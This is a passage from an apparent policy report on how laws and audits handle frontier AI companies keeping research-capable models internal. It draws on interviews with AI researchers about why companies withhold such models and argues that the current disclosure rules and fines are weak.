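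However, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, and doesn't have to establish what the latest internal model can do. In the research model example, an auditor could discover that the company had skipped a promised risk assessment, but a company that had promised little could pass. The audit is also yearly, so the auditor might not hear of a jump until many months later.

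Regulators need people who can understand the disclosures they receive, because a quarterly summary doesn't protect the public if no one reads it. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier of AI development. They asked for a team to do so and supported expanding the safety unit to 100 people.

### What researchers expect companies to do

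*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Eleven of them worked, or had worked, at frontier AI companies. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer on whether companies would keep research-capable models internal, half expected they would, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. On a looser question, whether companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for themselves, 17 of the 25 said yes.

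The most common reason for keeping a model internal, which came up in 12 interviews, was that selling it would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned scarce computing power. One estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would lose money by renting that computing power to customers. Six mentioned the risk that others would misuse or copy the model. However, ten thought the need for revenue and investment would push companies to release, and seven thought governments might step in.

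The numbers are a rough guide to opinion. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have had stronger views on secrecy than those who didn't. An AI model sorted the answers into categories. The interviews also took place before SB 53 became law and more than a year before Anthropic's shares were on sale.

The participants were also predicting release, which is a separate decision from disclosure. A company short of computing power has good reason not to offer a model to customers, but almost no reason to hide that it exists. A company afraid of misuse can disclose the danger and withhold the model, as Anthropic did in April. Competitive advantage, the reason participants gave most often, is the strongest of these reasons for silence, since just knowing that research has sped up may help a rival decide what to do.

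This makes voluntary disclosure least dependable in the case the laws handle worst, a model that only does research. A company that wants to sell a model has customers to impress and a legal duty to report. Neither reason applies to a research-only model, and the more it speeds up the company's research, the more the company gains from keeping it secret from rivals.

Companies sometimes volunteer such news anyway, as Anthropic did in its account of Model 2. But they choose when to do it and can stop, and the fines for breaking a rule are small. A first violation in New York or Illinois costs at most $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The strongest existing pressure is probably the ban on misleading statements. It applies to anything a developer chooses to say, which makes false reassurance risky but still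 allows a company to say nothing.

Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, but they were split over legal red lines. A rule requiring every developer to report large differences between its internal and public models would have support even among people who build the models. It would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of disclosing first, because a company could expect its rivals to disclose too.
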